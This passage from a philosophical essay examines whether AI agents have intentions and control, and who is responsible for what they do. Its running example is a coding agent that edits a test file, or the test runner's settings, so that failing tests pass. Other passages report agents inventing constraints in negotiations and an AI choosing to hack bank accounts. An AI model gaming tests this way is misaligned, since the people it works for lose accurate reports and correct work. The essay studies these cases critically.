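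They also drew many traces for each question, because an account that left out the hint might include it on another attempt. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of sixteen traces from gemma-3-4b-it would mention it was close to 90%. This is weak evidence about any single trace, because if each had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, about 89% of sets of sixteen would still contain a mention. The programmer has only the trace that preceded the edit, and needs to know whether it left out something important.

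Their main point is still right, because a hint can affect the answer in two ways. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes influence that passes through the trace from influence that bypasses it. A professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, find one and act on it. The argument would then be a real reason for the choice, even though the trace doesn't explain why the model went looking for it. If the influence bypassed the trace, the model would choose B whatever argument the trace contained. To find where in a trace an unacknowledged suggestion has its effect, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, hold the text fixed and compare the model's probabilities for each next token with and without the suggestion in the prompt.

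### Editing the trace

Researchers can also insert a reason and see whether the action follows. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Almost every list included an expected item, which in this example was Einstein. The researchers then began the model's reasoning trace with an instruction to leave Einstein out, and let the model continue. The inserted sentence gave either a plausible reason (pseudoscientists had exploited his name) or an extreme one (he was human and the model hated humans). Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned him.

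| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the expected item, nothing inserted | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Same, after a plausible reason | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Same, after an extreme reason | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Model later gave the plausible reason | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |
| Model later gave the extreme reason | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |

These large effects show that what is in the trace can change what a model does, but they are weaker evidence that it acts on *reasons*. Each inserted sentence contained both a reason for avoiding Einstein and the conclusion to avoid him. The absurd reason worked about as well as the sensible one in the Qwen models and better in DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because its wording was more forceful. A model that weighed the reasons should have followed the sensible one more often. So the experiment mainly shows that models carry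 out conclusions in their traces. Testing the effect of the reasons would require inserting the remark about pseudoscientists without the instruction to avoid Einstein.

The answers to the follow-up question are harder to interpret. Models often gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. But Hao and colleagues report asking the question after every insertion, apparently even when the item was still on the list. This would lower the rates, most of all for DeepSeek-R1, which resisted the insertion most often.

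Other researchers look at when a model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts the reasoning trace off at different points and estimates how confident the model already is. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) covers nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, and finds that models often settle on an answer internally and then go on reasoning as if they hadn't. Text written after the model has settled can't have led to the choice, though earlier text might have. A person who makes up her mind quickly may also go on listing considerations.

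### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe thought that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. She called this *practical knowledge*. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, give the example of a man sketching a robot. He knows he is drawing a robot because he grasps his own purpose, not because he watches his hand. If he has an AI tool draw the arm and someone asks why it is shaded that way, he may have to reply that this is just how the AI did it, in which case he has lost some of his practical knowledge. The programmer is in the same position, since she has to look at the test file to find out why her tests now pass.

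People who work together often don't fully understand what they are doing either. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may rely on the captain to know why it needs hauling, and Zhang and Varshney accept that the sailor still acts intentionally. They deny that anyone can rely on an AI system in this way, because they think giving and receiving reasons requires two conscious beings, but they assert this without testing it. If the coding agent's stated reasons reliably explained its edits, the programmer could learn from them why her files had changed, whether or not the agent was conscious.

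Zhang and Varshney focus on the user's knowledge, but the agent may also have practical knowledge of its own. If it writes "I'll replace 90 with 100" and then does so, the sentence isn't based on observation. If it typed 110 by mistake, the error would be in the typing, not in the sentence, as with Anscombe's shopper and his list. An explanation the agent gives afterwards is different, because the agent may get it by rereading its log, which the programmer could do equally well.

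The 2025 experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* were designed to rule out this kind of rereading. A self-report counted only if it was accurate, depended on the internal state it described, and didn't rely on the model's earlier output. The experimenters recorded the activity associated with a word such as "bread", added it to the model's activations, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one.

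In another of these experiments, researchers put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When the researchers also added the activity for "bread" before the word, the model was more likely to say it had meant it, and it sometimes made up an explanation. Adding the activity after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare what it said with its own earlier states, which is closer to practical knowledge than rereading a log. But the comparison misled it, because the researchers had chosen the word.

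Later work suggests that noticing an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models could often tell that something had happened without knowing what. When Qwen named the wrong word, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Some of the detections may not have been real, because injections also led Qwen to claim that it could feel its hands. With one of the better settings it did so 29% of the time, which was less often than it claimed to detect injected thoughts.

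Training also affects what models report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of injections. After the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, it detected 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) finds internal signs of detection in Qwen-32B even when the model denies noticing anything. A model's denial that it had a certain reason may therefore partly reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself.

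All these experiments involve planted concepts, usually single words, in conditions that don't occur in ordinary use. They don't show whether a model can identify what led it to take an action in the middle of a long task.

### Human rationalisation

People also give wrong explanations of their own choices. Lederman and Mahowald compare their results to an influential account by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who argued that people can detect that something has happened in their thinking but make up the details afterwards. A diner who orders the fish because the waiter praised it might sincerely explain that she felt like something light, but she still ordered it intentionally. Similarly, a false explanation from the coding agent would not show that it edited the tests for no reason or that it lied about its reason.

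If people rationalise so often, it would be unfair to require perfect self-knowledge of an AI system before ascribing an intention to it. But we usually have other grounds for thinking that the diner acts on reasons, such as what she orders when the fish is off the menu. With an AI agent, those grounds are often themselves in dispute. The agent is easier to study in one way, because a tester can restore it to the moment before the choice, change a single sentence and run it again.

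### Did the agent edit the tests because it thought they were wrong?

The programmer could use this advantage to investigate her coding agent by restoring the session to a point just before the edit and making one of the changes below. The last column assumes that the agent's real aim was the quickest pass.

| Change | If the stated reason moved the agent | If the reason was commentary |
|---|---|---|
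| Add a current price list that includes the discount | It goes back to the function | It still edits the tests, perhaps for a new stated reason |
| Replace the sentence in its trace with "The discount still applies, so the function is wrong" | It repairs the function | It still edits the tests |
| Cut the trace off before the sentence and make it act at once | It edits the tests less often | It edits them as often as before |
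| Make the real repair as quick as the edit | It still edits the tests | It repairs the function more often |

*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a procedure for replacing the sentence. The tester substitutes a step that contradicts the original, then has the agent regenerate everything after it. The replacement shouldn't include an instruction such as "so I'll repair the function", because the agent might simply follow it, as the models did with Einstein. The programmer would also need many runs of each kind, plus runs with irrelevant changes for comparison.

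The agent may have had both motives, either one strong enough to produce the edit. It would then still make the edit if only one were removed, as with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's bomber, so the programmer should also remove both by adding the price list and making the repair quick in the same run.

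## Does the system control its actions, or do its makers and users?

Suppose the programmer's runs show that her agent edited the test file because it wanted a quick pass. She might still doubt that the agent controlled the edit, since its developer may have trained it to value passing tests, and she herself told it to make them pass. List's account of free will offers a way to assess this. It has three conditions:

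- *Intentional agency*: the system acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- *Alternative possibilities*: there are different courses of action it could take.
- *Causal control*: those states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List takes the conditions from everyday and legal practice. A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all three, and a sleepwalker does not. Meeting them doesn't require breaking the laws of nature or having controlled everything that shaped one's character. So on List's view, being trained by a developer doesn't by itself deprive the agent of control.

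### Did the intention make the difference?

A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action, in List's sense, if the person would not perform the action without that state, and would still perform it with that state in other similar circumstances. For example, a committee member's intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to whether she raises her arm.

For the coding agent, the state might be the aim of getting the tests to pass by the quickest route. To check the first counterfactual, a tester would remove that aim, perhaps by editing the internal state that carries it. If the agent still copied the function's output into the test file, the aim made no difference. To check the second, the tester would keep the aim and vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of files and functions or the order of the tests. If renaming the function stopped the edit, the aim alone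 would not control it. Making the test file read-only would be too large a change, because an agent with the same aim would then need another route. The tester should therefore decide in advance which circumstances count as similar.

Suppose the agent has two motives, each sufficient on its own. The first counterfactual is then false of both motives, but it can still be true of the intention to edit the file, which both support. The test therefore works better for the intention closest to the action than for the motives behind it.

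One could also explain the edit by the exact state of the computer. List thinks that such low-level states are usually too fine-grained to control an action. Rounding one of the agent's activations slightly differently would normally leave the edit unchanged, so the exact state fails the first counterfactual, whereas the aim may pass it.

### How can a deterministic program have options?

A computer that follows a deterministic program has only one possible next step, and even the random numbers it uses to pick words usually come from such a program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description.

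Suppose the agent's first repair has just failed. Described at a high level, it wants the tests to pass, believes that they still fail and can write to both files. Very many exact states of the computer fit this description, but imagine there are only three, A, B and C. From A and B, the program goes on to edit the tests, and from C it goes back to the function. Anyone who knows the exact state can work out what will happen, but given only the high-level state, both actions are possible. List argues that the high-level possibilities are what matter for choice, provided the system is best explained at that level.

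A sceptic might object that "someone has tossed a coin" also leaves two results open, although the coin chooses neither. List can answer that the coin has no beliefs or goals, so it fails his first condition. A harder objection to answer is that nothing in the agent's aims settles whether it is in state A or state C. The more often the same aims lead to different actions, the less they control which action occurs, so meeting the second condition seems to make the third harder to meet.

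List's discussion of predictability suggests a way to reconcile them. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict this, but he still regards it as a choice. Several drinks are available to him, and his preference determines which one he orders. Similarly, the agent's permissions allow it to edit either file, and its aim could determine which one it edits, even if it edits the tests in every run. *Free will is real*, which builds on List's work, tries to describe the ability to act otherwise in empirical terms, without relying on notions of possibility.

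List doesn't claim that any current system has free will. Martela (2025) makes that claim in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, at least for agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone. He found that both seem to meet all three conditions, and he argues that we have to assume the latest agents have free will to understand and predict them. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, treats free will as a spectrum that covers artificial and biological systems.

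Martela calls these agents' free will "functional", to distinguish it from "physical" free will. List objects that the label makes it sound like a lesser kind, because he thinks free will exists only at the level of agents. Martela's evidence is also limited. The drone is fictional, so its abilities are stipulated. For Voyager, meeting List's threshold would require showing that treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative.

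### Is sampling a kind of choice?

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that systems built on next-token prediction lack the kind of free will that moral responsibility requires. In his view, a responsible agent must be able to bear commitments, which requires having states that mean something to the agent itself (he calls this *intrinsic intentionality*) and being able to take its actions as its own.

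Keshet illustrates the first requirement with a thermometer. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned but isn't mistaken, because the reading means something only to the people who use it. He illustrates the second with a promise. Someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has kept or broken it, and can stand by it or repudiate it. A model may assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, and he thinks it has no capacity to reconcile the two or to treat either as binding.

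The argument in Keshet's title concerns sampling, the random draw that picks each token from the probabilities the model has assigned. He holds that this randomness makes the output uncertain without making the system its author. He says the same of reasoning models, which may generate several solutions and pick the most likely, most consistent or highest-scoring one. In his view, they do this without recognising reasons as reasons.

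List could accept the point about randomness, since he doesn't think free will requires unpredictability. He and Keshet disagree about what happens before the sampling. Suppose the coding agent has a 90% probability of opening the test file and a 10% probability of opening the function. The programmer then adds a current price list that includes the discount, and the probabilities change to 5% and 95%. The sampling procedure weighs no reasons in either case, but a relevant reason has changed the probabilities. A developer can also remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, and Keshet would presumably still deny that the system chooses. So Keshet's argument depends mainly on his claims about meaning and ownership.

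Part of his case is that models learn only to predict text that people wrote, and that sampling happens after training. That describes pretraining, but Barandiaran and Almendros describe later stages in which a model generates its own chains of reasoning and training rewards the better ones. Its own samples therefore help shape what it does later. This doesn't show that the model has commitments, but it does mean that such training no longer uses only human writing.

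There is also some evidence about ownership. Claude models usually disowned, at least outwardly, the unrelated words that researchers had put into their replies. Keshet could answer that disowning a word means nothing to the model. He similarly replies to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic significance and authorship. On this view, it is hard to see what experiment could show that a model owns its actions. List's conditions are more useful for finding out whether the agent steered its edit, even if Keshet is right about what moral blame requires.

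### Whose goals are they?

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models have goals of their own, and compare them with a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever any observer thinks. In people, a network of habits and projects plays a similar role. For example, a philosopher struggles over a sentence because he thinks of himself as a philosopher and wants to make a good contribution.

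They find nothing comparable in a language model, which doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. They call its output *purpose-structured*, because the writing it learned from expresses people's purposes, and *purpose-bound*, because later training keeps it within limits that people find sensible. But they deny that the model cares about success. As evidence, they note that models can often identify their own errors when asked, but don't notice them until then.

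The coding agent responds to errors without a new request from the user, because the scaffold gives it the results of each test run. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that tools, memory and similar extensions make a model more of a source of its own interactions, though not a genuine agent. Their strongest point is that the agent has nothing at stake when a test fails. That is a good reason to deny that it acts for its own sake, but a weaker reason to deny that it controls its actions, since someone can drive skilfully to an address that means nothing to her.

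Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, traces a system's goals to the people who designed it. She accepts that AI systems can have a minimal kind of agency and can set sub-goals, but holds that these sub-goals serve higher-level goals set by people. In her example, an app monitors users' mental health and learns to recognise warning signs that nobody programmed. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. She argues that the workings of the software alone can't explain this caution, because it makes sense only given the designers' goal of encouraging people to seek help. Presumably she would also count the goals that Martela's agents create for themselves as sub-goals.

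A system's overall goal often comes from its makers or users, but that doesn't settle who controls how the system pursues it. List cites a parallel argument by Kendy Hess that a company acts from its own mechanisms for responding to reasons, even when outside forces seem to control it. A company can do this even if its founders wrote down its purpose.

Training can also produce an aim that nobody chose. The programmer didn't want her tests to pass if the function was wrong, and the agent's developer probably didn't either. Popa could correctly say that the agent failed to serve the human goal, but that wouldn't explain why it edited the tests.

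### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), describe a form of control that doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. They imagine a learner in a car with dual controls who chooses to turn right and does. If she had tried to go any other way, her instructor would have taken over and turned right. She couldn't have made the car go elsewhere, but she guided it, because the instructor never touched the controls. They call this *guidance control*. It requires that the mechanism behind the action be the agent's own and respond to reasons.

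A mechanism responds to reasons if it recognises a sensible range of reasons for acting differently and would lead the agent to act on at least some of them. The programmer could test this by giving her agent, in separate runs, a message that customers are complaining about being overcharged, a note from the finance team confirming the discount, and a company rule against changing tests. If the agent goes back to the function each time, that is good evidence that it responds to reasons. If it mentions the complaints in its trace and edits the tests anyway, it has at most recognised a reason without acting on it.

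Keshet says that language models fail even this condition, because statistical correlations govern what they do. But a statistical process would still respond to reasons if relevant facts reliably changed the odds in the right direction. Whether models do this well enough is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. For instance, the gift-card result showed that models changed their choices in response to something that is hardly a reason.

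Ownership is more difficult. Fischer and Ravizza think people make a mechanism their own as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as the source of what they do and as fair targets for praise and blame. If a manipulator secretly implants a mechanism in someone, it isn't that person's own, however well it responds to reasons. The question for an AI agent is then whether training is more like upbringing or manipulation.

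### Is training upbringing or manipulation?

The philosopher Derk Pereboom argues that control of this kind isn't enough for responsibility. He imagines a man who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In one version, neuroscientists have programmed him to reason selfishly, and in another, his family and community have trained him to. In the last version, ordinary causes have made him selfish. Pereboom argues that if the man isn't to blame in the first version, he isn't to blame in the last either, because none of the differences between them affects whether he is to blame. The argument is about human responsibility, but a language model resembles the programmed man more closely than any real person does.

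Martela compares developers to parents, who pass on their own moral convictions. The comparison is partly apt, since children don't choose the values they grow up with, and adults reward and correct them long before they can judge whether the corrections are right. Some training is also a little like asking a child to think again about what she has just said. In Constitutional AI, as Barandiaran and Almendros describe it, a model criticises and revises its answers using written principles, and the developer then trains it on the revised answers.

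Training looks more like manipulation than a child's upbringing does. A child can argue back, meets people with other views and eventually leaves home, whereas a developer selects the training data, changes the weights directly and can repeat the process until the result is satisfactory.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a standard that could separate the two. They hold that an agent's actions must be authentic, meaning that they don't result from manipulation or distortion by others. What the agent does should relate back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. They conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents. By this standard, a tendency that the coding agent had acquired from months of notes on the programmer's software would be a better candidate for its own than one that every copy of the model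 shares.

Pretraining also differs from manipulation because a manipulator normally overrides values that someone already has, and before pretraining there is no agent with values to override. This difference doesn't hold for later training, which changes dispositions the model has already acquired. It also doesn't hold when researchers alter a model's activations in the middle of a task, because they are interfering with a process that would otherwise have led to a different action.

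The manipulation objection counts more against responsibility than against agential control. We may doubt that Pereboom's programmed man is to blame, but he clearly still controls his actions, since he chooses his victim, makes a plan and adjusts it when something goes wrong.

### Instructions, tendencies and new means

The answer also depends on how the action came about. Suppose first that the programmer tells the agent to replace the three totals in the test file with the function's output. Her instruction determines which edit the agent makes, because it would have made a different edit if she had asked for one. The agent controls at most how it carries out the instruction, such as how it finds the right lines.

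The user who prompts a system doesn't control everything it does afterward. List compares a system waiting for a prompt to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only dormant. He also imagines a drone that watches a coastline for a long time and has to evaluate threats that nobody defined in advance. Its operators started it, but they don't decide each of its responses.

Now suppose training has made this model edit failing tests in most sessions, whoever is using it. The developer's choice of rewards may explain why this model does so more often than another, but it may not explain why the agent edited the tests in this session instead of repairing the function. If the agent leaves the tests alone when the repair is easy or when it learns that customers are paying too much, its own aims and beliefs still affect what it does. If it edits the tests regardless, training has left it with a habit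 it has little control over. The developer need not have controlled the edit in either case, since the developer may not have known about the tendency.

Finally, suppose that the test file is read-only. The agent discovers that the test runner has a settings file and edits that file so that the runner skips the three tests. Nobody asked for this, and nothing like it appeared in training. An aim and a belief about the test runner explain the edit well, so this is the best of the three cases for agential control. In practice, though, it may be hard to tell such a case from a trained routine.

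Surprising behaviour isn't always a means the system chose, as two of Popa's examples show. A Mars rover that learns how to explore falls into a hole, and a toy robot that learns to run around the apartment injures a child. Nobody specified either result, but the rover's fall isn't a means to anything, while the robot's running could be a way it found to entertain the child, with the injury as a side effect. Popa says that the designers should adjust both machines to serve their purposes and respect other norms such as safety. This is sensible advice about repairs, but it applies equally to a machine that chose a bad means and one that had an accident.

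### When agential and human control come apart

In the terms of *Free Will*, a system can have the power to pursue its aims and still be subject to control by others. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of self-driving laboratories, in which an AI system proposes hypotheses, designs experiments for a robotic platform to carry out, and uses the results to form new hypotheses. Such a laboratory can run for a long time without human feedback, but they say that people still prescribe what it does and how.

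Changes to the coding agent can therefore affect the two kinds of control differently:

| Change | Agential control | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer starts to approve every edit | Stays the same | Rises |
| Someone switches off the approval step | Stays the same | Falls |
| A model that plans better replaces the old one, and the approval step remains | Rises | Stays the same at first |
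| The developer trains the agent to keep to its instructions through long tasks | Rises | Rises |
| A fault makes sampling so random that commands no longer follow from results | Falls | Falls |

The better planner is the hardest case to judge. If it starts to write changes that the programmer can't follow, she can still reject them, but she no longer knows which to reject. She then has less control, even though the approval step hasn't changed. The driving instructor would have the same problem if he could reach the pedals but not see the road.

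## What do these ascriptions mean for moral and legal responsibility?

If the driving instructor takes a learner out when he can't see the road, and she hits a cyclist, the cyclist can reasonably blame him even though he didn't steer the car or want the crash. Similarly, the programmer's overcharged customers can ask who owes them a refund without knowing what the coding agent intended. But the agent's intentions may still affect whom they can blame or sue.

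### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Something is *causally* responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) mentions an account on which even a thermostat can be responsible in this sense, though the right response to a faulty thermostat is to repair it rather than condemn it. An agent is *morally* responsible if it is a fitting target for praise or blame. It is *legally* responsible if it must answer for the outcome in law, for example by paying damages.

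Intention alone establishes none of these. The coding agent could have intended to edit the tests but been stopped by a locked file, and then it would not have caused anyone to overpay. A wolf that stalks a sheep seems to have an intention in the working sense, yet we don't blame it morally and nobody can sue it. If the wolf has escaped from a private zoo, its keeper may be liable even if he was careful and meant no harm. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), note that the law has long made the owners and keepers of animals bear the risk.

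List accepts that a system could meet all his conditions for free will and still not be morally responsible, because responsibility also requires moral cognition, the ability to recognise moral considerations and judge one's options by them. It would be unfair to blame an agent without this ability for choosing badly. The coding agent might steer its edit skilfully without grasping that it is wrong to overcharge people. Language models can discuss such wrongs fluently, but that alone doesn't show that moral considerations guide what they do.

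According to Fleig-Goldstein, a responsible agent must be committed to the relevant norms, which involves accepting criticism and trying to do better after a failure. He doubts that researchers will soon be able to find such commitments inside a model, so he proposes a behavioural sign of them. A system has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards an aim if it keeps pursuing that aim as well as its resources allow, by changing its way of thinking when those resources change. For example, if we halved the coding agent's context and it were committed to honest reports, it should find a more compact way to keep track of its edits instead of leaving some out. This would be evidence that honesty matters to how it works, although an agent could presumably adapt just as well to pursue a goal it had never thought of as a duty.

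### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. But a learning machine changes its own behaviour in ways that neither can predict. If it then causes harm, it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine is not a fit target for blame either. Matthias concluded that we must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

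One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the particular harm. A dog owner can know that her dog bites without knowing whom it will bite. The developer of the coding agent may likewise know from testing that the model sometimes edits tests, without knowing which shop's invoices will be wrong. This reply narrows the gap considerably, but it doesn't cover harms of a kind that nobody had good reason to expect.

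Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) reply that there are several responsibility gaps, which need different remedies. For example, even if nobody deserves blame for the wrong invoices, someone may owe the customers an explanation. Nyholm's view that people and machines often act together also helps, since it directs attention to whoever supervises the machine.

Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) developed the idea of *meaningful human control* partly to prevent such gaps. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control and arrived at two conditions:

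- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
- *Tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

The coding agent failed the tracking condition because its edit did not respond to the programmer's reason for wanting the tests to pass, which was to charge customers correctly. Whether the tracing condition also fails depends on the company. If the programmer was new and nobody had told her that agents sometimes edit tests, we can't trace the edit to her in the required way, but we may be able to trace it to the manager who gave her the agent.

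These conditions require more than the ability to direct, correct or stop a system. Someone who clicks "approve" all day without understanding the changes can stop each one, but this doesn't make the system responsive to her reasons. But a system could meet both conditions while nobody was watching it. The conditions are more useful for designing a system than for compensating people afterwards, because they don't settle who should pay when a company fails to meet them.

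### Two views of intent in law

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. Liability in criminal law, copyright and free-speech law often depends on intention, so a company might escape liability by using a program to do what a person would otherwise have done. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this with objective standards, which compare conduct with what the law expects, regardless of what anyone intended. They would apply these standards to the people and companies that design, deploy and use AI. In copyright, for example, they would give a company a fair-use defence if it had done enough to reduce the risk of infringement, so that courts didn't have to examine every output.

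Gervais and Nay think the law can keep using the concept of intent for AI, because courts have never taken it to mean only what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes by attributing employees' knowledge and intentions to the companies.

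Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal doctrine. They list five factors that favour this: the system shows initiative, it persists despite obstacles, its design induces people to rely on it, nobody can explain its behaviour, and it works in a high-risk setting. The same conduct could count as intentional in tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, but not in criminal law. The system would not become a legal person, and any liability would fall on the people or companies behind it.

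Only initiative and persistence are evidence of an intention in the working sense. A system doesn't become more likely to have one because children use it or because its developer can't explain it. Those facts may still be good reasons to make a company prove it was careful, but calling the system's behavior "intentional" because of them is partly a decision about who should bear the risk.

To test persistence, Gervais and Nay had an agent build a password-protected web server while the environment produced faults such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials, the agent never switched to a different goal, and it usually tried a new approach instead of repeating a failed command. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran these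 experiments and made the first evaluation of the results, so it would be useful for others to repeat them. Unlike a devaluation test, the experiments don't distinguish a goal from a habit, so they are better evidence of what a company should expect when it deploys such agents than of whether the agents have goals.

The two approaches would often make the same company liable, but not always. Suppose a company's sales agent tells a buyer that its software has passed a security audit that never took place, and no employee knew about the claim. A court that followed Gervais and Nay could treat the false statement as intentional and hold the company liable, as if a salesperson had lied. A court that followed Ayres and Balkin would presumably examine the company's precautions. If the company had tested its agent thoroughly and monitored its messages, it might be liable under Gervais and Nay's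 approach but not under Ayres and Balkin's.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose another approach, a legal fiction for tracing culpability through AI systems that act with considerable independence but are not legal persons.

### A crime and a defective product

Theft normally requires intent. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider whether he had criminal intent. Juries usually infer intent from the circumstances.

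If a trading system works out for itself how to manipulate a market, prosecutors may find nobody who intended the manipulation. Gervais and Nay oppose ascribing a guilty mind to the system, because we can't blame or punish it in any morally meaningful way. They would instead ask whether the people who deployed it were reckless, meaning they knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignored it. If those people deliberately avoided testing the system, a court might treat them as if they had known what the tests would show. But recklessness is not enough for crimes that require a purpose to harm or deceive. Gervais and Nay suggest new offences of endangering people by deploying AI without adequate controls, and think criminal law should remain a last resort.

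A claim for defective design doesn't require intent. In the American Law Institute's standard formulation, a product is defectively designed if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Gervais and Nay's main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. She sued that October for wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

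Her case depended on showing that the service was a product, that its makers could have foreseen that young users would become dependent on it, and that a safer design was available and would have made a difference. She didn't need to show that a chatbot had wanted to harm her son. According to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide linked to Character.AI*, she told Congress that the platform had no way to alert an adult when a child was spending too much time with chatbots. The defendants argued that the chatbot was a neutral tool and that its output was protected speech. In 2025, the court refused to dismiss the case on those grounds.

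Gervais and Nay also argue that if a company programs a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot does so by exploiting their vulnerabilities, the resulting harm is the design goal successfully carried out. This confuses the goal with a side effect of pursuing it. The chatbot would intend the long conversations but not the harm under Ward and colleagues' test, because even if the harm were guaranteed anyway, it would have just as much reason to keep the user talking. The distinction doesn't protect the company, however, since a manufacturer also has to guard against foreseeable side effects.

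No court will now decide whether this design was defective unless the settlement fails. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that Garcia reached an agreement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google in January 2026. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms. According to Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, the agreements still needed to be finalised and approved by the courts. The 2025 ruling therefore shows only that a claim of this kind can survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

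### Whom do people hold responsible?

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five experiments on how people judge such cases. They recruited British and American participants online and told them about an incident in which someone hacked bank accounts. The participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party had caused the losses. The effect size in the table is the average difference between the two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. By a common convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

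| What happened | Participants | AI | Person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 50 | 80.4 | 42.2 | 0.78 |
| The same, in a second experiment | 56 | 79.5 | 50.9 | 0.69 |
| The user told the AI to hack | About 55 | 62.2 | 82.0 | 0.52 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 52 | 78.1 | 48.0 | 0.58 |
| The AI told a person to hack, and the person did | About 80 | 56.6 | 83.1 | 0.67 |

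Participants rated the AI as the main cause when it had chosen the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. They also judged people more harshly than AI systems for the same choice. When the AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, the person's average blame rating was about 94 and the AI's about 26, an effect of 1.80.

The fourth experiment, with 159 participants in the analysis, added the developer. In one version, a malicious user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite finding in tests that it could suggest attacks on banks. The causality ratings were 85.7 for the user, 77.9 for the developer and 54.3 for the AI. The difference between the developer and the AI was large (effect size 0.84), while the difference between the user and the developer was small (0.27) and not statistically significant. In another version,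 the user only asked for money, and the developer had failed to run adequate security tests. Participants rated the developer and the AI about equally in that version. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI's.

Carro and Lagnado say that these results run counter to the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts autonomously. But Matthias's argument is about whether it is *fair* to hold them responsible, and people may do so unfairly. The developer was also obviously at fault in both versions of the experiment. A better test of the gap would describe a developer who had followed every reasonable precaution. The results also don't show when people ascribe intentions to AI, because participants read that the AI had "decided, autonomously" to hack the accounts.

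### Would ascribing intention to AI excuse companies?

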